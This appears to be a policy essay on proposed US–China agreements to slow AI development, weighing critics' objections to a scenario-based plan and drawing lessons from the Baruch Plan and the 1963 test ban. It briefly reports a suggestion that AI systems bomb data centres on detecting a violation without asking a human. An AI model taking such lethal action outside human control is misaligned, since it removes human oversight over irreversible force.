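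Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He would welcome a better design. He thinks that even without one, transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be better than the present situation, and governments could muddle through the rest case by case.

The critic was not satisfied, because leaders have to weigh the deal before signing it. They would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one, since their greatest rival would be able to cripple their economy at any time. They would also lack a clear warning. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

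Kokotajlo compared the plan to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two were more or less enemies before the alliance and spied on each other during it, yet their staffs were in constant contact about who would attack where and who would supply what. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side working together like that, rather than a treaty signing with no continuing cooperation. This explains why the plan has so few rules. But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see, and their alliance ended soon after that enemy was defeated. Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on whether they had a common enemy.

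### Dry tinder

Davidson's main criticism is that compute keeps building up while the deal holds. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then using dry wood to build structures for studying the fire. He calculates from the group's figures that total compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also start using all the algorithms that the Consortium had published and banned almost immediately.

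How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who is almost certain that the present race ends in extinction would see a faster race as hardly worse. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and expects limits on compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, could think that a failed treaty would be far more dangerous than no treaty.

Mutual destruction is supposed to prevent this, and Davidson sees three ways for it to fail. Detecting a violation could take days, by which time the explosion might be over. A cheat could defend its data centres, or copy its models elsewhere before losing them. His greatest worry is that the injured government would choose not to act. In the nuclear case, the fear of retaliation stops a government from striking. Here the same fear would stop the injured government from destroying the cheat's machines, because it would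 lose its own in return, yet the plan depends on it destroying them. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against such destruction would be far greater.

Friedman fears the opposite. He thinks data centres within an enemy's easy reach invite pre-emptive attack, sabotage or hasty destruction in a false alarm, since each side must use its advantage before losing it. Both criticisms could be right, because governments could be too slow to act against real cheating, which is ambiguous at first, and too quick to act in a panic.

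As a tentative remedy, Davidson suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This brings back the machine enforcer of *AI 2027*. The blog Bayesian Investor considers the hope that AI could one day hold governments to their promises, but objects that AI's powers of enforcement will still be weak when Plan A needs them.

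Davidson also suggests reversing the plan by banning new chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. If this turned out to be a mistake, governments could start building again, whereas few would agree to demolish existing data centres. But software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and the reasoning of small, efficient models is harder to follow than that of very large ones. The AI Futures Project discussed the idea in its post on further research and thought a version that limits compute would be easier to enforce. It is still unclear which approach is safer, and Davidson suspects that the group isn't sure either.

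### Unlikely events and ready plans

Many opponents of the plan reject its premise that superintelligence is coming, rather than its diplomacy. The writer Ramez Naam calls the danger "a made up threat" and the proposed controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin finds the plan naive, but says that if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030, he would think the alternatives worse. A deal first needs a shared danger, and even Americans who follow AI closely disagree about whether one exists.

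To get around this, Buterin proposes that the two camps agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or a very severe pandemic, and commit to taking a slowdown seriously if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who could make such a promise and who would keep it, given that AI developers have already crossed many supposed red lines.

Some critics object that too many improbable things must go right. Mowshowitz replies that a scenario without unlikely events is even more unlikely. He points to the covid-19 pandemic, when governments closed businesses and handed out trillions in cash, which would have sounded absurd in January 2020. He is right that improbability alone does not discredit a scenario. But the certainty that something surprising will happen does not make any particular surprise more probable, and each surprise a plan needs makes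 it weaker. Each government could also decide on its pandemic measures alone, without trusting a rival.

Covid better supports a different point, that preparation in the quiet months would have helped a great deal. This is Alexander's main reason for publishing the plan now. Echoing Milton Friedman's remark about crises, he asks opponents what they expect the government to do instead once the crisis is obvious. *The scramble*, an essay on how a deal to slow AI might come about, starts from an emergency meeting with the president. It argues that the government will not spend years building a bureaucracy that understands AI risk or verification, so officials will have to use whatever exists. If so, the groundwork would have to come from private groups like the one behind the plan, and it would reach negotiators without having passed through any government's ministries, armed forces or legislature.

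Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. In August 2026 he told Lawfare that he might regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He disagrees with those most suspicious of China, who say that America can do nothing until Beijing commits itself. He thinks demand for domestic rules exists whatever China does, and that a working system at home would make a deal easier to get. Because much Chinese progress builds on American progress, slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones. The revised order partly meets Friedman's call for domestic legislation that could survive a change of leaders.

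## The Baruch Plan and why it failed

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States offered to hand the dangerous parts of the atomic industry to an international authority and, at the end of the process, to give up its atomic bombs. The offer became known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations. It was the kind of sweeping offer that *AI 2040* only assumes. The Soviet Union never accepted it, and historians now know a good deal about why.

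### How the offer took shape

A few people were thinking about international control of the bomb before it existed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe begin with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling it, but didn't specify how control would work. Churchill said Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information and inspections by an international body.

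Hardly anyone could discuss these ideas while the bomb was secret, so serious planning began only after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada jointly called for international control. Bush gave James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, a plan in which countries would first share basic science and then admit inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more pliable, and he took up a version of the plan when he found it didn't. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to propose a UN commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946.

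### Ownership in place of inspection

Byrnes also set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. He did this partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. The committee turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others how atomic energy worked and wrote much of the text. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March.

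The consultants believed that inspection alone could not stop countries from making bombs. The same mines, refineries and reactors can supply power stations or bombs, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to work out what its owners intended. The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, should own and run every mine, refinery and plant that produced bomb material. Anyone else who ran such a facility would be breaking the rules, whatever they claimed it was for. Countries could still operate power stations and laboratories, under licence and with fuel from the Authority.

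The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities also depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel. Oppenheimer thought the Authority could mix in another form of the same element, so that the fuel would still produce power but would not explode. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with enough effort. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, attacked the idea almost at once, and it never worked.

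They also planned for the system's collapse by having the Authority spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with them all. This was a milder form of the data-centre swap in *AI 2040*, and it carried a similar risk. Baruch later estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The control system would have shortened the warning everyone relied on, as Davidson fears *AI 2040* would.

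### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining, and he made a survey of the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's earliest tasks.

His other additions concerned punishment. In the speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded penalties for illegally possessing a bomb, seizing the Authority's property or interfering with its work. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions, and Baruch said there must be no veto to protect a government that broke the agreement.

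The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when an adequate system of control was in effective operation. Even this was subject to American constitutional processes, so Congress could still have refused. Baruch left the stages to the Authority's charter and did not say who would judge whether the system was adequate.

### Moscow's order of steps

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his own three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Governments would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would have six months to pass laws against violations, according to a news report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Two committees under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto,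 would organise the exchange of scientific information and check that countries kept the agreement.

Gromyko argued that no country could keep the secret of atomic energy for long. By August, according to the press report *Atomic Energy Control*, he was saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), in the Otago Daily Times, objected that the proposed ban would come without inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely.

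The dispute over the order of steps is easier to understand in light of what each government would have had if the process had stopped halfway.

| Order of steps | Where the process stops | What the United States holds | What the Soviet Union holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | During the talks | Its bombs and plants, with production continuing | Its own secret programme |
| Baruch | After the survey of uranium and thorium | The same, plus knowledge of Soviet deposits | Its programme, now easier to find and attack |
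| Baruch | After the Authority takes over dangerous plants | Its existing bombs and the skill to make more | No bombs, but any Authority plants on its soil |
| Baruch | After the Americans give up their bombs | Its skills, and any Authority plants on its soil | Information shared by the Authority, and any plants on its soil |
| Gromyko | Three months after entry into force | Its plants and skills, but no bombs | Its secret programme, which nobody has inspected |

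The sequence of steps in Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union most exposed partway through, when it had revealed its resources but the Americans had not yet given up any weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped after the survey without losing much. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process.

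Gromyko's sequence would have left the Americans vulnerable. They were sending their soldiers home, the Soviet army in Europe was much larger, and many officials thought the bomb deterred it. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, relying on a promise that no inspector could check.

The United States also had a weakness to hide, as it had about seven bombs at the end of 1946. A war plan drawn up in January 1946 had called for 196 because the planners did not know the real number. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. Full disclosure would have shown Moscow that the American nuclear threat was much smaller than it looked.

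A disarmament sequence that protects both sides is hard to design when only one has the weapon. The governments in *AI 2027* can disarm in step because both have chips to replace, whereas the Soviet Union had no bombs to trade in 1946.

### Ten votes out of twelve

Soviet diplomats worried that they were losing the argument. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes cables that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, exchanged in late 1946. On 12 October a scientific adviser to the delegation, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the UN as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

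On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed within two days, and in December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that used most of Molotov's wording. The American and Soviet positions seemed to be converging, but Molotov wanted the inspectors to work within the Security Council system, which would have preserved the Soviet veto.

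On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote came six and a half months after Baruch's speech, roughly as long as the treaty takes in *AI 2027*. Diplomats can evidently draw up a comprehensive scheme and win a large majority for it in that time. But the vote settled nothing, because the Soviet Union, the only government whose consent mattered, could still block the report in the Security Council.

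The Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. By then the plan was a "dead letter", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how the commission admitted a stalemate in its third report in May 1948. In a draft directive that November, the Soviet position was still that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, the talks stopped in November, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

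### Would better terms have worked?

Many historians think Stalin would have refused any terms. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed letting foreign missions into the country. Holloway warns against taking the cables on inspection as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement, since Stalin could gain politically by criticising the American plan while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb," but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin refused partly because of what he expected of the Americans, and it is harder to say how he would have answered an offer he believed. His actions, at least, fit the simpler view that he wanted a bomb whatever Washington did.

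Others blame Baruch for spoiling a workable offer. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought his campaign against the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. By insisting on the issue in public, Baruch made it difficult for the United States to drop the demand, though it would have lost almost nothing by doing so.

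But the main Soviet objections also applied to the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Under it, the Americans would have given up their bombs last, with no date for ending production. Skobel'tsyn thought that any international body in charge of atomic energy would probably be American in practice, which was an objection to international ownership itself. Baruch's changes made a poor offer worse from Moscow's point of view, but there is little evidence that the original would have succeeded.

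A more cynical explanation is that neither government was negotiating sincerely. Zaidi and Dafoe find a good deal of evidence for this by the second half of 1946, when American officials were continuing the talks mainly for propaganda. Baruch's team expected the United States to stay ahead for decades and preferred no agreement to a riskier one. Truman lost interest as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, according to whom Moscow put forward Gromyko's plan as propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

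The explanation fits the drafting of the plan less well. The consultants seem to have believed that their scheme could work, and Craig and Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with the Soviets than Roosevelt was at the end of his. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a coalition of people who supported control for different reasons. Some feared an arms race, while others wanted credit with the public or a chance to blame Moscow when the talks failed. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, urged the cabinet to seek a deal with the Soviets just before he retired, when doing so could do him little harm. Such a coalition can get a radical proposal made official policy, but many of its members will drop the proposal as soon as it requires sacrifices.

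Secrecy and spying also made agreement less likely. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Public support for international control fell, and Truman sided with those who wanted the armed forces to have a strong role in atomic policy. He appointed Baruch the following month. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected policy towards Moscow, partly because American officials had known about some of it since 1943.

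Secrecy did clearer harm inside the American government. Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected it much sooner, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely. Officials who believed Groves had less reason to trade away the American monopoly. This helps explain American reluctance but not Stalin's, since his spies had told him a good deal about the American project.

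Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and they consider more drastic changes that might have. One is a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, which the historian Vladislav Zubok thinks might have followed if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. Another is a successful American strike on the Soviet programme. Some Americans proposed imposing the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. But the public was tired of war, and the Americans had few bombs and did not know where to aim them.

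### The six conditions in 1946

Few scenarios have a *triggering crisis* as severe as the one before the Baruch Plan. The worst war in history had just ended with the destruction of two cities. The crisis led governments to begin negotiating within months, but they did not reach an agreement.

*Shared danger* was weaker than it looked. American scientists and much of the public were frightened, and Groves shocked an audience in 1945 by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. But the decision-makers were calmer. Many in Washington expected to win an arms race, and Stalin does not appear to have feared either the race or the bomb.

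The United States and the Soviet Union lacked an *acceptable relative position*. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had the larger army, so each was asked to give up its advantage, or its chance of catching up, before it felt safe. Zaidi and Dafoe think parity in both kinds of force would have made an even bargain easier to find.

The plan also lacked *tolerable verification*. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders also feared what openness might do to their regime. Later theorists have used this conflict between inspection and secrecy to explain why arms control is rare.

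The groundwork for the plan was impressive but one-sided. The consultants produced a detailed scheme in about two months, without Soviet input. Wu faults the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Friedman similarly criticises *AI 2040* for treating a technical problem as if it were the political one.

Support in the United States was broad and confused. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought their country could not keep it for long. In October, 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use the bomb, but only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council. It is not known whether the Senate would have approved the plan, because it never had a treaty to consider.

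The Baruch Plan's failure shows that a terrible shock and a ready plan are not enough to produce an agreement. At least two other conditions were missing, so this case can't show which absence was fatal. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, and they advise learning more from how officials formed their beliefs and strategies than from how the episode ended. The American and Soviet proposals covered every atomic weapon, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the two governments could have agreed on something smaller, such as a limit on testing.

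## What the Cuban missile crisis changed, and the 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which restricted nuclear testing, in August 1963. This was 17 years after Baruch's speech and nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Their diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1958, and President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were already exchanging private letters about one a month before the crisis. Many people have nevertheless concluded that the fright produced the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes the two leaders as starting their letters about a ban after Cuba, once they realised how urgently they needed to slow the arms race.

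### Fallout and the first halt

On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about eight megatons (equal to eight million tons of TNT) and got about 15. Radioactive fallout spread much further than they had planned for. It sickened the people of another atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one crew member died. Within weeks Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

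The treaty took more than nine years to form if Nehru's call counts as the first official proposal. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* starts from a Soviet proposal of May 1955, which makes it a little over eight years.

Unlike most dangers that arms control addresses, fallout harmed people in peacetime, including people whose governments had no nuclear weapons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. It cites a later American government study which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. American public support for a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. President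 Eisenhower also worried about his country's reputation, telling his advisers in 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

For years the governments could not agree on which other measures should accompany a test ban, and both sides delayed this fairly small agreement by tying it to a much larger one. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban as part of a general disarmament plan, soon asked for it separately, and in June 1961 tied it to general disarmament again. Until January 1959 the Western powers wanted it to come with other measures, such as an end to the production of bomb material.

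The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether cheating could be detected. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that no country could hide a nuclear explosion, so a ban would need no inspectors. Eisenhower replied that the Soviet Union could hide all but the largest tests in its vast territory. In the summer of 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to establish what instruments could detect. A test in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect, and sends out sound waves and a radio pulse. An underground test produces a tremor that can look like an earthquake. The scientists concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect air tests as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But they didn't settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when inspectors could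 visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

The day after the scientists finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests and then stopped, and talks on a permanent treaty began in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The moratorium lasted almost three years without a signed agreement or inspectors.

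The moratorium on nuclear testing is the closest real counterpart to the pause in *AI 2040*, in which governments stop the training of new models while they negotiate lasting rules. It took about ten weeks to arrange, without a war scare, so rivals can agree to a temporary halt quickly, though they can also end one quickly. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. Khrushchev later denied breaking any agreement, because nobody had signed one. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

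### Three inspections or seven

The Geneva talks stalled over underground tests. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that might have been nuclear tests, and the Soviets at first demanded a veto over the visits. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that if the governments agreed on a number of visits in advance, nobody would need to vote on each one. This was a concession, but the two sides then argued over how many visits to allow.

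| Period | American position (visits a year) | Soviet position (visits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials privately discuss 100 | Khrushchev says "no large number" |
| Early 1960s | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20, then 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Last positions | 7, though Kennedy would consider 6 or even 5 | 3 |

The American figure of 20 inspections a year was based on sampling a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would find at least one test about 27 per cent of the time, and seven visits about 53 per cent. Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious places first. Seven visits were therefore worth having, and even three would have worried a government planning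 a series of tests. Some of Eisenhower's officials reasoned this way and were ready to accept an imperfect system that would deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one that would be sure to catch it.

A scientific mistake had made the problem look worse than it was. In January 1959 American officials announced, based on their own underground tests, that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet diplomats called this a diversion. According to Burr and Montford, the Soviets were right to challenge the numbers, because the American air force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error, much as secrecy had protected Groves's mistaken forecast about the Soviet bomb.

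Baruch would also have recognized Khrushchev's reason for resisting inspectors. Khrushchev later wrote that if he had let them in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

The negotiators nearly succeeded anyway. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would halt temporarily. The leaders only had to settle the number of inspections and the length of that halt, and they were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of an agreement in Paris.

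The 1961 crisis over West Berlin, the Western-held part of the city deep inside communist East Germany, did more damage. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the middle of it. On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, appealed for an immediate end to atmospheric tests that produced fallout, according to a chronology from ICAAD. Khrushchev refused. On 9 September he declared that testing could end only if the West accepted his terms for a German peace treaty and complete disarmament, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a newspaper digest from Real Time 1960s.

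### The letters on either side of the crisis

A year later the two leaders were much closer to an agreement. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, dated 28 September 1962, Khrushchev (1962) offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water if both countries also stopped underground tests for five years while they negotiated about them. If those talks failed and the Americans resumed underground tests, he would consider himself free to test anywhere. In the same letter he protested about American threats to Cuba, where Soviet missiles were secretly arriving.

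Kennedy discussed the letter with his advisers the next day and read aloud part of its passage on testing (*Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition). He replied on 8 October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the two sides were "within striking distance" of a treaty covering air, space and water. He rejected the condition because he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if a different negotiation failed. He proposed trying to finish by 1 January 1963.

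On 16 October Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade of the island, and both countries readied their forces for war. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

That day the leaders wrote to each other about disarmament. Kennedy proposed that they give priority to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban "as we step back from danger", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that with the Cuban crisis over, they could solve the "far simpler question" of testing, and he accepted two or three inspections a year. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* records that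 at dinner that day the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that the two sides now disagreed only about the number of inspections.

This is the best evidence that the crisis mattered, because Khrushchev himself made the connection. But the Soviet Union had already proposed about three inspections before withdrawing the offer in late 1961, so he was largely returning to his position before the Berlin crisis.

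The offer also rested on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Washington might accept two to four inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote on 28 December that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. To Moscow it must have looked as if the Americans had raised their demand as soon as Khrushchev agreed to it. In a *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, sent in April 1963, Kennedy was still trying to persuade him that there had been "an honest misunderstanding". By then the compromise had failed. Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to get spies into his country.

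Private contacts continued, and Khrushchev agreed to Kennedy's suggestion of sending a personal envoy. On 15 April, Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev together, reminding him that they had each told him in October that they meant to renew their efforts on disarmament (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who met both leaders, carried messages between them. Diplomats call unofficial talks of this kind "Track II", and Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, gives Cousins a part in the breakthrough.

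On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for a relaxation of Cold War tensions. He announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing, and that the three governments would meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. The governments had already arranged the Moscow meeting before the speech, but the speech probably improved the mood there.

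Ten days later the two countries signed the hotline agreement, which set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Of their 1963 agreements, this one owed most to the crisis, when their messages had taken hours to arrive. They signed it less than eight months after the crisis, but it limited no weapons, so neither side needed to inspect anything and Kennedy did not need the Senate's consent.

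### Ten days in Moscow

On 2 July Khrushchev publicly called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, no longer insisting on a halt to underground tests. Harriman and a British minister, Lord Hailsham, began talks in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the text on 25 July. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented Moscow's answer to the Baruch Plan in 1946, signed for the Soviet Union. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

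The negotiators finished in ten days because they left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Each side could already detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater with its own instruments. The text was also short, and its central idea was familiar because the United States had proposed some version of a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, links the speed of the Moscow talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberations.

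Two hostile powers wrote the 1963 test ban treaty in under two weeks that July, but negotiators had already tried almost every other version of a test ban. A scenario that began in mid-July would leave out those earlier attempts. The negotiators reached agreement by dropping the hardest part, whereas the governments in *AI 2027* agree to it.

Kennedy also had to make concessions to win the Senate's consent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had argued in April 1963 that the country needed to test "in all environments" to keep its superiority. If they had testified against the treaty, the Senate would probably have rejected it. They supported it once the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better means of monitoring the Soviets. Kennedy's officials then campaigned hard for the treaty, which was popular with the public after years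 of protests against fallout.

### What the treaty left undone

The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and so removed the danger that had frightened the public. Underground tests became more frequent, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. They continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, so both sides could keep designing new warheads. Khrushchev had warned Kennedy in his September 1962 letter that a partial ban would create "a kind of illusion" that the competition was ending. He accepted a partial ban ten months later, and said publicly on 26 July 1963 that the treaty "does not mean an end of the arms race", according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*.

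France and China never signed the test ban. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted about 50 in the South Pacific. Kennedy had hoped that the ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but it failed to do so in China's case.

Governments signed a ban on all nuclear explosions, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, in September 1996, 42 years after Nehru's call. It is still not in force because 44 countries named in the text must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Burr and Montford note that instruments can now detect any test above about one kiloton with high probability, which is far better than the Geneva scientists managed. Since better instruments have removed much of the obstacle that defeated the negotiators in 1963, other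 obstacles must also have kept the treaty from taking effect. Opponents in Washington have doubted that the ban can be verified and have also wanted to keep the option of testing.

### How much was due to Cuba?

Between October 1962 and July 1963, Khrushchev stopped insisting on a halt to underground tests. Any explanation of the treaty has to account for this decisive concession, because he and Kennedy had already agreed on nearly everything else in the final text eight days before the crisis began.

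The crisis made both leaders more interested in a test ban, and Khrushchev's December letter shows that he saw a link. But he was still rejecting a partial treaty in the late spring of 1963, half a year after the crisis. If fear alone had moved him, he would probably have accepted Kennedy's terms in November, when it was greatest. The crisis seems to have led him to renew his offer on inspections, and he accepted a partial treaty only after that offer failed.

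Khrushchev's quarrel with China explains the timing better. During the Moscow talks, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was also in the city, attacking Soviet policy. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate Beijing for refusing to cooperate on a highly emotional subject. In the same month, according to a Wilson Center account of the Warsaw Pact, Khrushchev tried to bring Mongolia into the Soviet-led alliance, which would have turned the pact against China. He finished the test ban on the eve of the summit at which his allies forced him to drop the plan. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join in action against the Chinese bomb programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest and said that a nuclear China would be "more restrained".

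The Soviets also feared a West German bomb, and were alarmed by American plans for a nuclear force that would include European allies. As early as 1958, American officials suspected that Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to stop other countries from building bombs. This motive was constant from 1958 to 1963, so it helps explain why Khrushchev wanted a ban but not why he accepted a partial one in July 1963.

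Fallout best explains what the treaty covered. The public wanted an end to the tests that spread radioactive debris, and the treaty banned those and allowed the others. Detection favored the same scope, because instruments could detect the banned tests from far away. The negotiators were lucky that the tests the public feared were also the easiest to detect. It isn't clear that AI offers a similar coincidence, because the training runs that frighten people most may not be the easiest to see.

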